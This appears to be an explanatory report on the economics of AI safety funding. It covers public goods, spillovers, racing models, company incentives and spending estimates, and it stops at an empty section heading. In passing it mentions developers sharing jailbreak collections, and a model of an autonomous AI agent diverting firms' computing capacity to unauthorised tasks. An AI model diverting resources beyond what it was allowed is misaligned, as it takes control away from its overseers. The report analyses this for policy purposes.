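# Public Funding for AI Safety Research and the Speed of Commercial AI Development

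## Public goods, safety research and capability research

AI safety research aims to reduce the chance that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm. It is done by frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general AI models), universities, non-profit groups and government institutes. Much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for the research. Economists generally expect private buyers to pay for too little of such goods, which gives governments a reason to fund them. Some people in the field also think that a safe system takes longer to build than an unsafe one. If they are right, funding research and slowing commercial development are two ways to make AI systems safer.

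AI safety research includes alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluation (testing what a model can do and tends to do), and safeguards such as filters and monitors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, instead divides the technical work into three stages: assessing risk, building systems that behave as specified, and monitoring and correcting them after release. It leaves out policy research and counts only work that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful".

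Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a typical piece of safety research, which the AI developer carried out with the company AE Studio. A model that has learned virology can help a scientist make a vaccine or help an attacker design a pathogen. The researchers wanted to shut off the dangerous knowledge, and as little else as possible, while keeping it available to trusted users.

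Capability research is meant to let AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. That small change let researchers train networks with far more layers than before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) credits it with greatly advancing the frontier of deep learning.

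Success is also much harder to demonstrate in safety research than in capability research, because a safety researcher has to show that nobody can make a system do something, rather than that the system can do it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 99.9% on a safety test, where the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the score.

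### Work that is both

Much research improves both safety and capability. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. It is a safety technique because training a model to do what people want makes it easier to control, but it also improves the model's performance and makes it easier to sell.

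Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out in *Safetywashing* how common this overlap is. They combined models' results on ordinary ability benchmarks (standard tests) into a single capabilities score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. Scores on alignment and truthfulness tests rose with it. Scores on tests of bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) had little to do with it, and more capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy and the risk of helping to make weapons.

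The study covers models from 2024 or earlier. A correlation of this kind does not make the tests worthless, because a model that gives truer answers may well be both safer and more capable. But a funder who paid for higher scores on the alignment tests might have ended up paying for bigger models.

Some writers think it is a mistake to distinguish safety research from capability research. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an obedient AI will also obey someone who wants help building an unsafe one, and that better interpretability tools help developers build faster. The objection is fair about effects, which depend on who uses a result and how. Sorting research by its purpose is cruder, but a funder has to choose between proposals before anyone knows their effects.

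### Four kinds of good

Economists sort goods into four categories by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if people who do not pay can be kept from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which any number can enjoy. Land is excludable because it can be fenced, but a streetlight is not, because it also lights the street for neighbours who did not pay for it.

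| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | *Private good:* food, a flat; a company's own safeguard on its own model | *Club good:* a film in a cinema; a shared test suite open only to members |
| **Non-excludable** | *Common resource:* fish in the sea | *Public good:* national defence; a published alignment method |

A published alignment method is a public good because any developer can use it without leaving less for others. Until it is published, its inventors can keep others from using it. Published capability research, such as the work on residual networks, is also a public good, but a company can hope to earn back the money it spent on the research by selling what it builds with the results.

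Information shared through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, is an example of a club good. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named six member firms in testimony in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. Each firm can test its own models against a collection without using it up for the other five, and a start-up outside the agreement has no claim on it.

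Safety tests are imperfect public goods. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate at several levels of access. MLCommons' *Technical Users* lists 1,200 openly licensed demonstration prompts, a practice test that draws on about half of the full set, and an official test whose full prompt set stays secret. Secrecy protects the test, because a developer who has seen the prompts can train a model to pass it. Unlike a method, a test can therefore lose its value through use. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), which treats shared benchmarks as public goods, adds that somebody has to keep renewing them as models improve, at rising cost.

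The safeguard counts as private even though anyone could in principle copy its code. The encyclopedia makes the same distinction for steam engines, where the idea is a public good but a particular engine is not. A filter running on one company's servers uses that company's computing power and staff time, and screens only that company's traffic. Companies also have reasons to keep the details to themselves. Bucknall and colleagues say that the specific measures protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, must remain confidential, although developers could agree on common standards for them.

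An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price. A spillover is the part of a research result's value that goes to people who did not fund the research. Free riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it.

### AI safety as a global public good

In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and called for AI safety to be recognised as a global public good, one whose benefits reach every country. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, placed the meeting in the tradition of the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) discuss the idea at greater length in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, published in March 2025 by the Oxford Martin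 AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. They ask how well AI safety meets the economic definition of a global public good.

Those who call safety research a public good argue that although its inputs are rival and excludable, such as compute (the computing power used to train, study and run AI models), money and specialists' time, its output is largely knowledge, which is non-rival. Companies can hold that knowledge back for a while through intellectual property, but researchers often post papers openly, and advances in interpretability or robustness tend to spread. The research also protects people beyond the company or country that funds it, because the harm from an AI accident or attack can cross borders. Each company or country therefore gains from what others spend and has a reason to spend less itself.

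The argument is weakest on openness. Researchers have usually published their results, but this is only a custom, and companies or governments could drop it if they came to see safety results as a competitive or military advantage. Blomquist and colleagues concede that states might want to keep safety tools private. Even then, the last part of the argument would hold, that nobody can exclude a country from the benefit of fewer dangerous accidents.

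Supporters of the idea disagree about what the public good is. Blomquist and colleagues compare four international statements from 2024. The Venice scientists meant safety protocols and ways of verifying them. The 21 researchers and policy specialists who signed the Manhattan Declaration at the United Nations General Assembly meant scientific understanding. A Chinese report released in Shanghai stressed the ability to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body included all of these along with the infrastructure that poorer countries lack.

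### Knowledge, measures and low risk

Distinguishing three meanings of "AI safety" clears up much of the confusion. *Safety knowledge* is what researchers have found out. *Safety measures* are what a developer does to its own model. *Low risk* is the condition everyone benefits from when harmful systems are rare or well guarded. For vaccines, the equivalents are the formula, the dose a person receives and the absence of an epidemic.

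The published description of the off switch for virology is knowledge, and a public good. A developer that builds the switch into its next model is taking a safety measure for its own product, at its own expense. If fewer people can then get a model's help with a pathogen, everyone is at lower risk, including people who have never used AI.

Any of these can change without the others. A developer may read about the method and skip it because applying it takes time, uses computing power or reduces performance (a burden known in the field as the alignment tax). Another may invent a better switch, keep it secret and still protect the public by using it. A government that funds research gains knowledge, but whether the research also lowers risk depends on what developers do.

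Public goods also differ in how many contributors they need. Blomquist and colleagues borrow a classification from the study of global public goods. A "best-shot" good needs only one success to benefit everybody, and they suggest that a breakthrough in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification) might be one. The worst performer sets the level for everybody with a "weakest-link" good, as when a disease survives in the one country that fails to watch for it. They include basic monitoring in this class, because it is needed wherever anyone builds or uses AI. Other goods depend on the sum of many efforts. Their example is agreed standards, since a developer can move to wherever the rules are lightest.

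Concentrated public funding is well suited to producing knowledge, which is often a best-shot good, meaning that its supply depends on the largest single contribution. Such funding may do little to lower risk, because low risk can be a weakest-link good, which depends on the smallest contribution.

### Three difficulties with the label

A handful of companies and states build the most capable AI systems, and Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could blur these developers' accountability by suggesting that everyone is responsible. The label might also discourage companies from doing safety research if others expect them to give away results they paid for. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with domestic measures. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the United States first improved the safety of its own reactors, and those improvements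 later contributed to international standards.

The overlap between safety and capability research creates another problem when countries are rivals, because a state that shares a safety advance may also make its rival's AI systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work can be cleanly separated from capability research, such as tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, procedures for handling incidents and shutdown mechanisms. They list technical alignment research and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check) as closely tied to capability.

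Safety work that can be separated from capability research may still be hard to share. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as harder for rivals to cooperate on than agreed protocols or ways of verifying claims about AI systems, partly because testing a model for help with chemical or biological weapons involves sensitive security information. The Singapore Consensus gives a more optimistic view, comparing some kinds of safety work to the aviation safety information that competitors Boeing and Airbus share.

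Poorer countries have a different complaint. They had little say in how AI developed, and safety requirements could slow their access to its benefits. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that emissions limits would hold back their industry, and the eventual treaty recognised "common but differentiated responsibilities". Some critics reply that safe AI would eventually enrich every economy, but a government can hardly tell its citizens to wait for that. The complaint applies much more to required safety measures than to safety knowledge. A poor country can get a published method for free, although it may lack the specialists to use it.

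### A country that pays alone

A public good can still be provided when not everyone contributes. The economist Mancur Olson observed in 1965 that some groups, which he called "privileged", have a member who gains enough from a good to provide it even if no one else contributes.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two people would each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each is therefore better off not paying, whatever the other does, and no station gets built even though together they value it at 200. If one of them instead values the station at 200, that person can pay the full 150 and still come out 50 ahead, so the station gets built and the other person listens for free.

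Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may be in this position with AI safety. A country with a large population and economy to protect might gain more from reduced risk than all of the research would cost. If so, it should pay even if every other country free rides, although that would be unfair to it.

Such a country would tend to stop spending once another dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit at home, even if that dollar would still do good abroad. Blomquist and colleagues also expect a great power to favour standards that suit its own interests and preserve its technological lead. If several powers each act alone, they may push one another into racing, which would undo some of the safety gained from their separate spending.

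## Why companies fund too little safety research

A company deciding whether to pay for safety research weighs the costs and benefits as a country acting alone would, but it receives a far smaller share of the benefit. Companies do fund some of this research, because safer products are easier to sell. Economists have three reasons to expect them to fund too little: others get much of the value of the research, others suffer much of the harm when a system fails, and a company that takes time to be careful may lose the market to one that does not.

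### Spillovers

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out when a society should pay for a public good. Samuelson's rule adds up everyone's benefits before comparing them with the cost. Society should fund the good if

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > c

where b₁ is what the good is worth to the first person, bₙ what it is worth to the last, and c the cost. If the amount can vary, as a research budget can, society should keep spending until the last dollar brings just one dollar of benefit to everyone combined.

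A company considers only its own benefit, b. In an invented example, a safety result costs $100m to obtain and is worth $30m to each of five frontier developers. It is worth another $1bn to everyone else, mostly because it makes accidents less likely. The table shows the net gain at that cost and at a cost of $300m.

| Who pays and benefits | Result costs $100m | Result costs $300m |
|---|---|---|
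| One developer alone | −$70m | −$270m |
| Five developers together | +$50m | −$150m |
| Society as a whole | +$1,050m | +$850m |

Each of the five developers would gain $30m from the $100m result, so none would buy it alone. If all five split the cost, each would pay $20m and come out $10m ahead. But if one stayed out, it would get the $30m benefit for free, and the other four would still go ahead because they would pay only $25m each. If a second developer dropped out, the remaining three would gain a total of $90m, less than the result costs, and the project would collapse. The five could guard against this with a contract that takes effect only if they all sign.

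Even with such a contract, the developers would turn down the $300m result, because together they get only $150m of its $1.15bn value. Any such result that costs between $150m and $1.15bn needs money from somebody else. Joint research, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests as one way to avoid a race to the bottom, can therefore fix free riding among developers, but it doesn't give them a reason to pay for benefits that go to the public.

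A developer can also reduce the spillover by keeping its result secret. Its rivals then do without the result or pay to rediscover it, and the public loses most of the protection it could have provided.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives reasons to expect large spillovers in AI safety. Economists find that algorithms and other intangible assets spill over more often than other kinds do, and basic research requires a lot of money up front. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks companies are more likely to underfund exploratory work, such as the search for systems that are safe by design or come with mathematical guarantees, than research like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers have put great effort into refining and which pays off in their own products. Exploratory work may require a scientific breakthrough, and whoever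 paid for it would struggle to keep it to themselves.

### A provider and its customers

A company may fund too little safety research even when it has paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build it into their services. The firms might be travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it may give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency, not the provider, then pays a penalty or loses some of its reputation. The provider earns its money from access fees.

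The players move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which improves the model for every agency.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to buy for its own use.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell, and compete for customers.

Everyone looks ahead to the later steps, so Tsoy solves the game from the last step backwards.

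The provider spends its money on safety before it negotiates fees with the agencies. A safer model saves the agencies money, and the bargaining splits that saving between them and the provider. Suppose another $8m of training would prevent $10m of accidents, and the provider has enough bargaining power to capture half of the saving. It would spend $8m to earn $5m, so it forgoes the training, although the industry as a whole would gain $2m. The agencies would be willing to cover the $3m difference if they acted together, but each bargains alone and has no reason to pay for its competitors' safety. The provider underinvests more when it charges by the amount of text processed than when it charges a flat subscription, because it captures less of the saving.

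Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Gaining those customers benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. By Tsoy's formulas, a given cut in costs is worth 2.3 times as much to an agency as to the industry when five agencies sell moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1). The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

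More competition can reduce total safety spending, because each new rival takes sales from the others and leaves them less to gain from a safer chatbot. The provider's own safety spending, however, tends to rise with the number of firms, because a single round of training helps all of them. In a big enough market, the provider may do all the safety work itself.

The agencies also cut back when the provider does more. The total level of safety in the model does not change until the agencies have cut their own spending to zero. A government that paid the provider for extra safety training could therefore mostly be saving the agencies money.

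Tsoy's result covers everyday faults, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as a company adds training data. It doesn't cover catastrophic risks. A travel agency notices when its chatbot upsets customers, because they complain or go elsewhere, but it has much less reason to notice if the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Harm to people outside the sale

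The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes harm to outsiders as a typical market failure. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a real person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm, not the user or the developer. Developers have even less reason to prevent harm that is spread thinly across many people, slow to appear or hard to trace.

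Courts could in principle make developers pay for the harm their models cause. In practice, the developer shares responsibility with others, such as the company that built the application and the person who used it. The records needed to link the harm to a particular design choice are often private. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law is adequate for such cases.

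A court cannot collect more than a company owns. If a developer worth $500bn caused $5tn of damage, it would lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it would count at most a tenth of the risk when deciding how careful to be. This limit matters less for smaller disasters. Trout asked whether AI developers could pay a $20bn claim, and concluded that the largest listed companies almost certainly could, while some start-ups might not. Trout had previously treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem, but changed position after finding that competition and spillovers probably matter at least as much.

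Investors can also overlook the costs they impose on others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that hand their computing capacity to an autonomous AI agent, which may divert some of it to a task nobody authorised. Investors consider the possible loss when they value the capacity, but each treats the chance of a loss as fixed and ignores how its own investment increases the danger for other firms.

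For many kinds of accident, however, there is a good case that the market encourages safety research. Language models sometimes present invented claims as fact, which puts off banks and other customers who cannot tolerate errors. Trout argues that a developer who solved this problem would gain a large advantage, so competition encourages the research. Markets are best at handling frequent faults that annoy paying customers.

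Companies have less incentive to prevent rare catastrophes than common failures. A developer that cuts the chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 has nothing to show its customers, and a start-up that is quickly spending its investors' money may not survive long enough to benefit. Fear of a damaged reputation is also a weaker incentive than it seems, because a disaster at one company would probably damage the public's trust in all of them. Each company therefore bears only part of the loss that its carelessness could cause.

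Trout offers some evidence that developers neglect these risks. The press has reported that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing the model. OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% said that safety research deserved more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, which suggests that respondents were most worried about neglect of the severe risks. This evidence is consistent with a shortfall but does not measure one. Experts, for example, can think a field deserves more attention without knowing what additional funding would achieve.

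### How a race trades safety for speed

A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Bengio and colleagues see the same pressure on governments, which increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

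A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The highest capability a team can have is μ. At μ = 1, the capability gap between the best and worst possible teams equals what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The higher μ is, the more capability matters and the less there is to gain by dropping precautions.

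The simplest case is the one where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, three quantities decide whether it was worth it:

- Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ.
- Winning, instead of watching a rival win, is worth s × e.
- The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it now has an extra ε chance of causing a disaster.

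The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens when se/μ = 1/n. Solving for s gives a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, which is complete safety.

With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If enmity is half as strong (e = 0.5), the risk falls to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. Every team in this model would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from success, so racing can make developers cut safety even when they would be among the victims.

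The formula also shows why the alignment tax matters in a race. If new research halved the speed that a team gives up for each unit of safety, the effect would be the same as doubling μ, and teams would choose twice as much safety, up to the maximum. For the two bitter rivals, the risk would fall from 50% to zero. The effect in a real race would be less clear-cut, but the model gives a reason to fund research that reduces how much precautions slow teams down, because teams will then take more precautions without being forced to.

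Reducing enmity never increases the risk in any version of the model. Adding teams usually does, but it can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. For example, at half enmity and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to just over 1% with five.

The effect of information is harder to guess. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for two teams:

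| | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, talent matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity, talent matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams racing to build AI are always safest when none of them knows its own capability or its rivals', because a team that learns it is weak takes more risks. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest needs to worry only about the runner-up. It can be careful if it has a long lead, but it cuts its precautions if the race is close. This can be safer or more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability, depending on how hostile the teams are and how much talent matters. Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew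 how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now test one another's released models, but not the stronger ones they keep in-house.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the tiniest lead wins outright, that each team decides once, and that the number of teams does not affect what each can spend. Economists have since relaxed all three assumptions.

Later work mostly supports the finding that a race with more developers is more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though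 each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

When firms have more money and compute, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk depends on that threshold. A small number of firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk, whereas the risk goes up if many firms are racing. A government that cut every developer's computing power could therefore make a race between two or three companies more dangerous.

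Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much racing speeds up AI development. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all three to maximise their joint value, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

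Gan separates the effect of racing from that of shared harm by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the total danger for companies to accept it. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. Companies acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, but a company in the race would require 8.3%, which is 33 times as much. Of that 8.3%, 0.25 points make up for receiving profits later, and another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 points arise because a company that delays is more likely to lose the commercial prize.

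The 7.5 depends on assumptions. Gan assumed a size for the prize and that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then calculated how much an early finish must improve a company's odds of winning for that to be its best choice. The 18 months and the 75% are also judgements, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts about AI. The shared rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute, nearly a complete stop. The share of the difference in risk between racing and the shared rule that is due to the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if the prize is removed first, but only 39% if each company first has to count all the danger it creates. The more robust finding is that the two forces multiply, so a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take much bigger risks for the same prize.

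Gan also finds that spillovers could be useful. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so spillovers would discourage capability research as they do safety research, and companies would slow to the pace of the shared rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize for finishing first is large compared with what every surviving company keeps. If the prize is small, they speed up. With Gan's numbers, the two effects cancel out and rivals don't change speed. A bigger sacrifice does slow them, but only part of the way. The benefit of one company's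 caution therefore depends on how valuable first place is, which nobody has measured.

**Information.** Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness has held up less well. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* presents a formal model of rival states in which news about a competitor can raise or lower the risk. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, and the risk rises when they learn the race is close. Races are usually most dangerous when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and Armstrong and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which any lead does. Luck plays a larger part in real research, so openness is probably less harmful than they feared.

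Firms sometimes need to see each other's progress in order to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Slowing down together is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other notices. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that would stop if and only if their rivals did. When they cannot observe each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will give up first.

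In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI firms race if the danger is small compared with the profits. The danger grows with how far the leading AI exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as researchers learn more. If the danger is large, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. In between, both racing and waiting are stable, and the firms' behaviour depends on what they expect of each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the view that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

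According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if two countries are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind will wait to use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

Two models give different predictions of how developers would respond to better safety research. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes firms more willing to hold back, because they can keep growing without outpacing safety research. Gan finds that it makes them speed up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the cases Gan tried, the speedup cancelled between about a quarter and a third of the benefit. In both models, people are still safer with the better research than without it.

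There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player race over at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

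Players took no fewer risks when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Both results contradicted the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. A later analysis found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, though this pattern was statistically weaker. These findings fit the idea that rivals push each other to take risks. But the players were volunteers in a game, not company boards, and their risky choices could not harm anyone else.

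### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks competition can also spread good practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A company publishes its safety methods so that others can copy them, and adopts responsible practices that attract the best staff. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

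In Samuelson's rule, a good reputation raises b, the company's own benefit from the research. The developer in the invented example would lose $70m by paying for the $100m result by itself. If publishing the result also brought in recruits and customers worth $80m, the developer would gain $10m overall and would pay for the research without help.

Most of the evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices is Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in the claim. Some public facts are consistent with it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. In 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government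 and six technology companies, later recommended similar steps across the industry. Imitation may explain both cases, but so may pressure from governments, a few of which had begun to turn some of these practices into law. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence so far on whether the voluntary measures work in the long run.

A company's reputation depends on what outsiders can see. Job candidates can compare published policies, but they can hardly tell whether a company ran its most expensive tests properly or dropped a promising line of research that would have taken ten years. The race to the top should therefore improve visible practices more than slow, exploratory research, which companies are already reluctant to fund because of spillovers.

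Amodei accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that his strategy of gaining influence over rivals by taking the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. But he has concluded that companies should not be left to set the pace by themselves, and he now wants legislation to slow development at the frontier.

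## Spending, staffing and pace in safety and capability work

Capability work gets far more money than safety research, but estimates of the ratio range from about 100:1 to more than 10,000:1. Frontier developers seldom publish separate figures for safety, and people who quote a ratio often define both safety and capability spending differently.

### What the totals count

Grants are the easiest part of safety spending to add up, because funders announce them. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) puts world spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100m. That figure can hardly include AI companies' own safety teams, because their pay alone would probably exceed it.

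Adding up those teams requires deciding who belongs to them. A frontier developer employs researchers who study alignment, testers who attack its models to find weaknesses, moderators who deal with abusive users, and policy staff who talk to governments. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an article on staffing at four developers, warns that a single count of "safety" staff can lump these different jobs together. Moderation is expensive for any service with many users, so including it could raise the total a lot, although most of it would not help anyone control a more capable model. Security is harder to classify because guarding a model's weights protects the company's property but also keeps a dangerous model away from people who would strip out its safeguards.

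Donated compute is also hard to count as spending. In August 2026 the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and no cash changes hands, so some analysts might count a $50,000 grant in full and others might not count it at all.

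The definition of capability spending varies at least as much as that of safety spending. The narrowest definition covers researchers' pay and the compute for their experiments. A wider one adds the training runs that produce finished models, and the widest includes all investment in data centres, even though they also serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share includes any safety research the company does. Gan also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use, so even a developer's own accountants would have to decide how to divide the spending among these uses.

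### Grants and public contracts

Philanthropic funding has grown quickly from a small base. Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest donor, gave $46m to AI safety in 2023, according to *AI Governance through Markets* (2025). In July 2026 the donor, now called Coefficient Giving, promised $160m to one non-profit, Resolution, which had started the month before. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the funder's biggest technical safety grant so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

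Only $108m of Coefficient Giving's $160m grant to Resolution is unconditional. The other $52m depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much compute it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant will fund theoretical and experimental work on alignment, much of it partly automated, and a small part will go to researchers elsewhere. The announcement doesn't give a spending period, so the full $160m should not be included in the total for 2026. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a smaller grant of $36m to support Redwood Research, another safety non-profit.

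These sums are large for the field but tiny by the industry's standards. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts US private investment in AI at $285.9bn in 2025. At that rate, investors invested $160m in AI about every five hours.

The same survey compares the $285.9bn of private investment with about $20.4bn in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024. One year of private investment was 14 times as large as those 12 years of public money, and nearly 170 times the public average of $1.7bn a year. European governments committed about $3.7bn in contracts over the same 12 years, including $1.6bn from the United Kingdom.

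None of these figures measures spending on safety, and most of them cover ordinary research or purchasing. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 US federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mentioned AI. Agencies had committed $7.2bn under these contracts, which could eventually be worth $91.8bn. The Defense Department held 98.9% of that potential value. A government can therefore become a very large AI customer without funding much safety research.

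Public funding specifically for safety is much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's grant programme, the Alignment Project, had reached £27m when the institute announced its first 60 grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That total includes contributions from partners, so not all of it is public money. OpenAI commits $7.5m to the same project in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, so adding a government total to a company total may count that $7.5m twice.

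### People and compute inside companies

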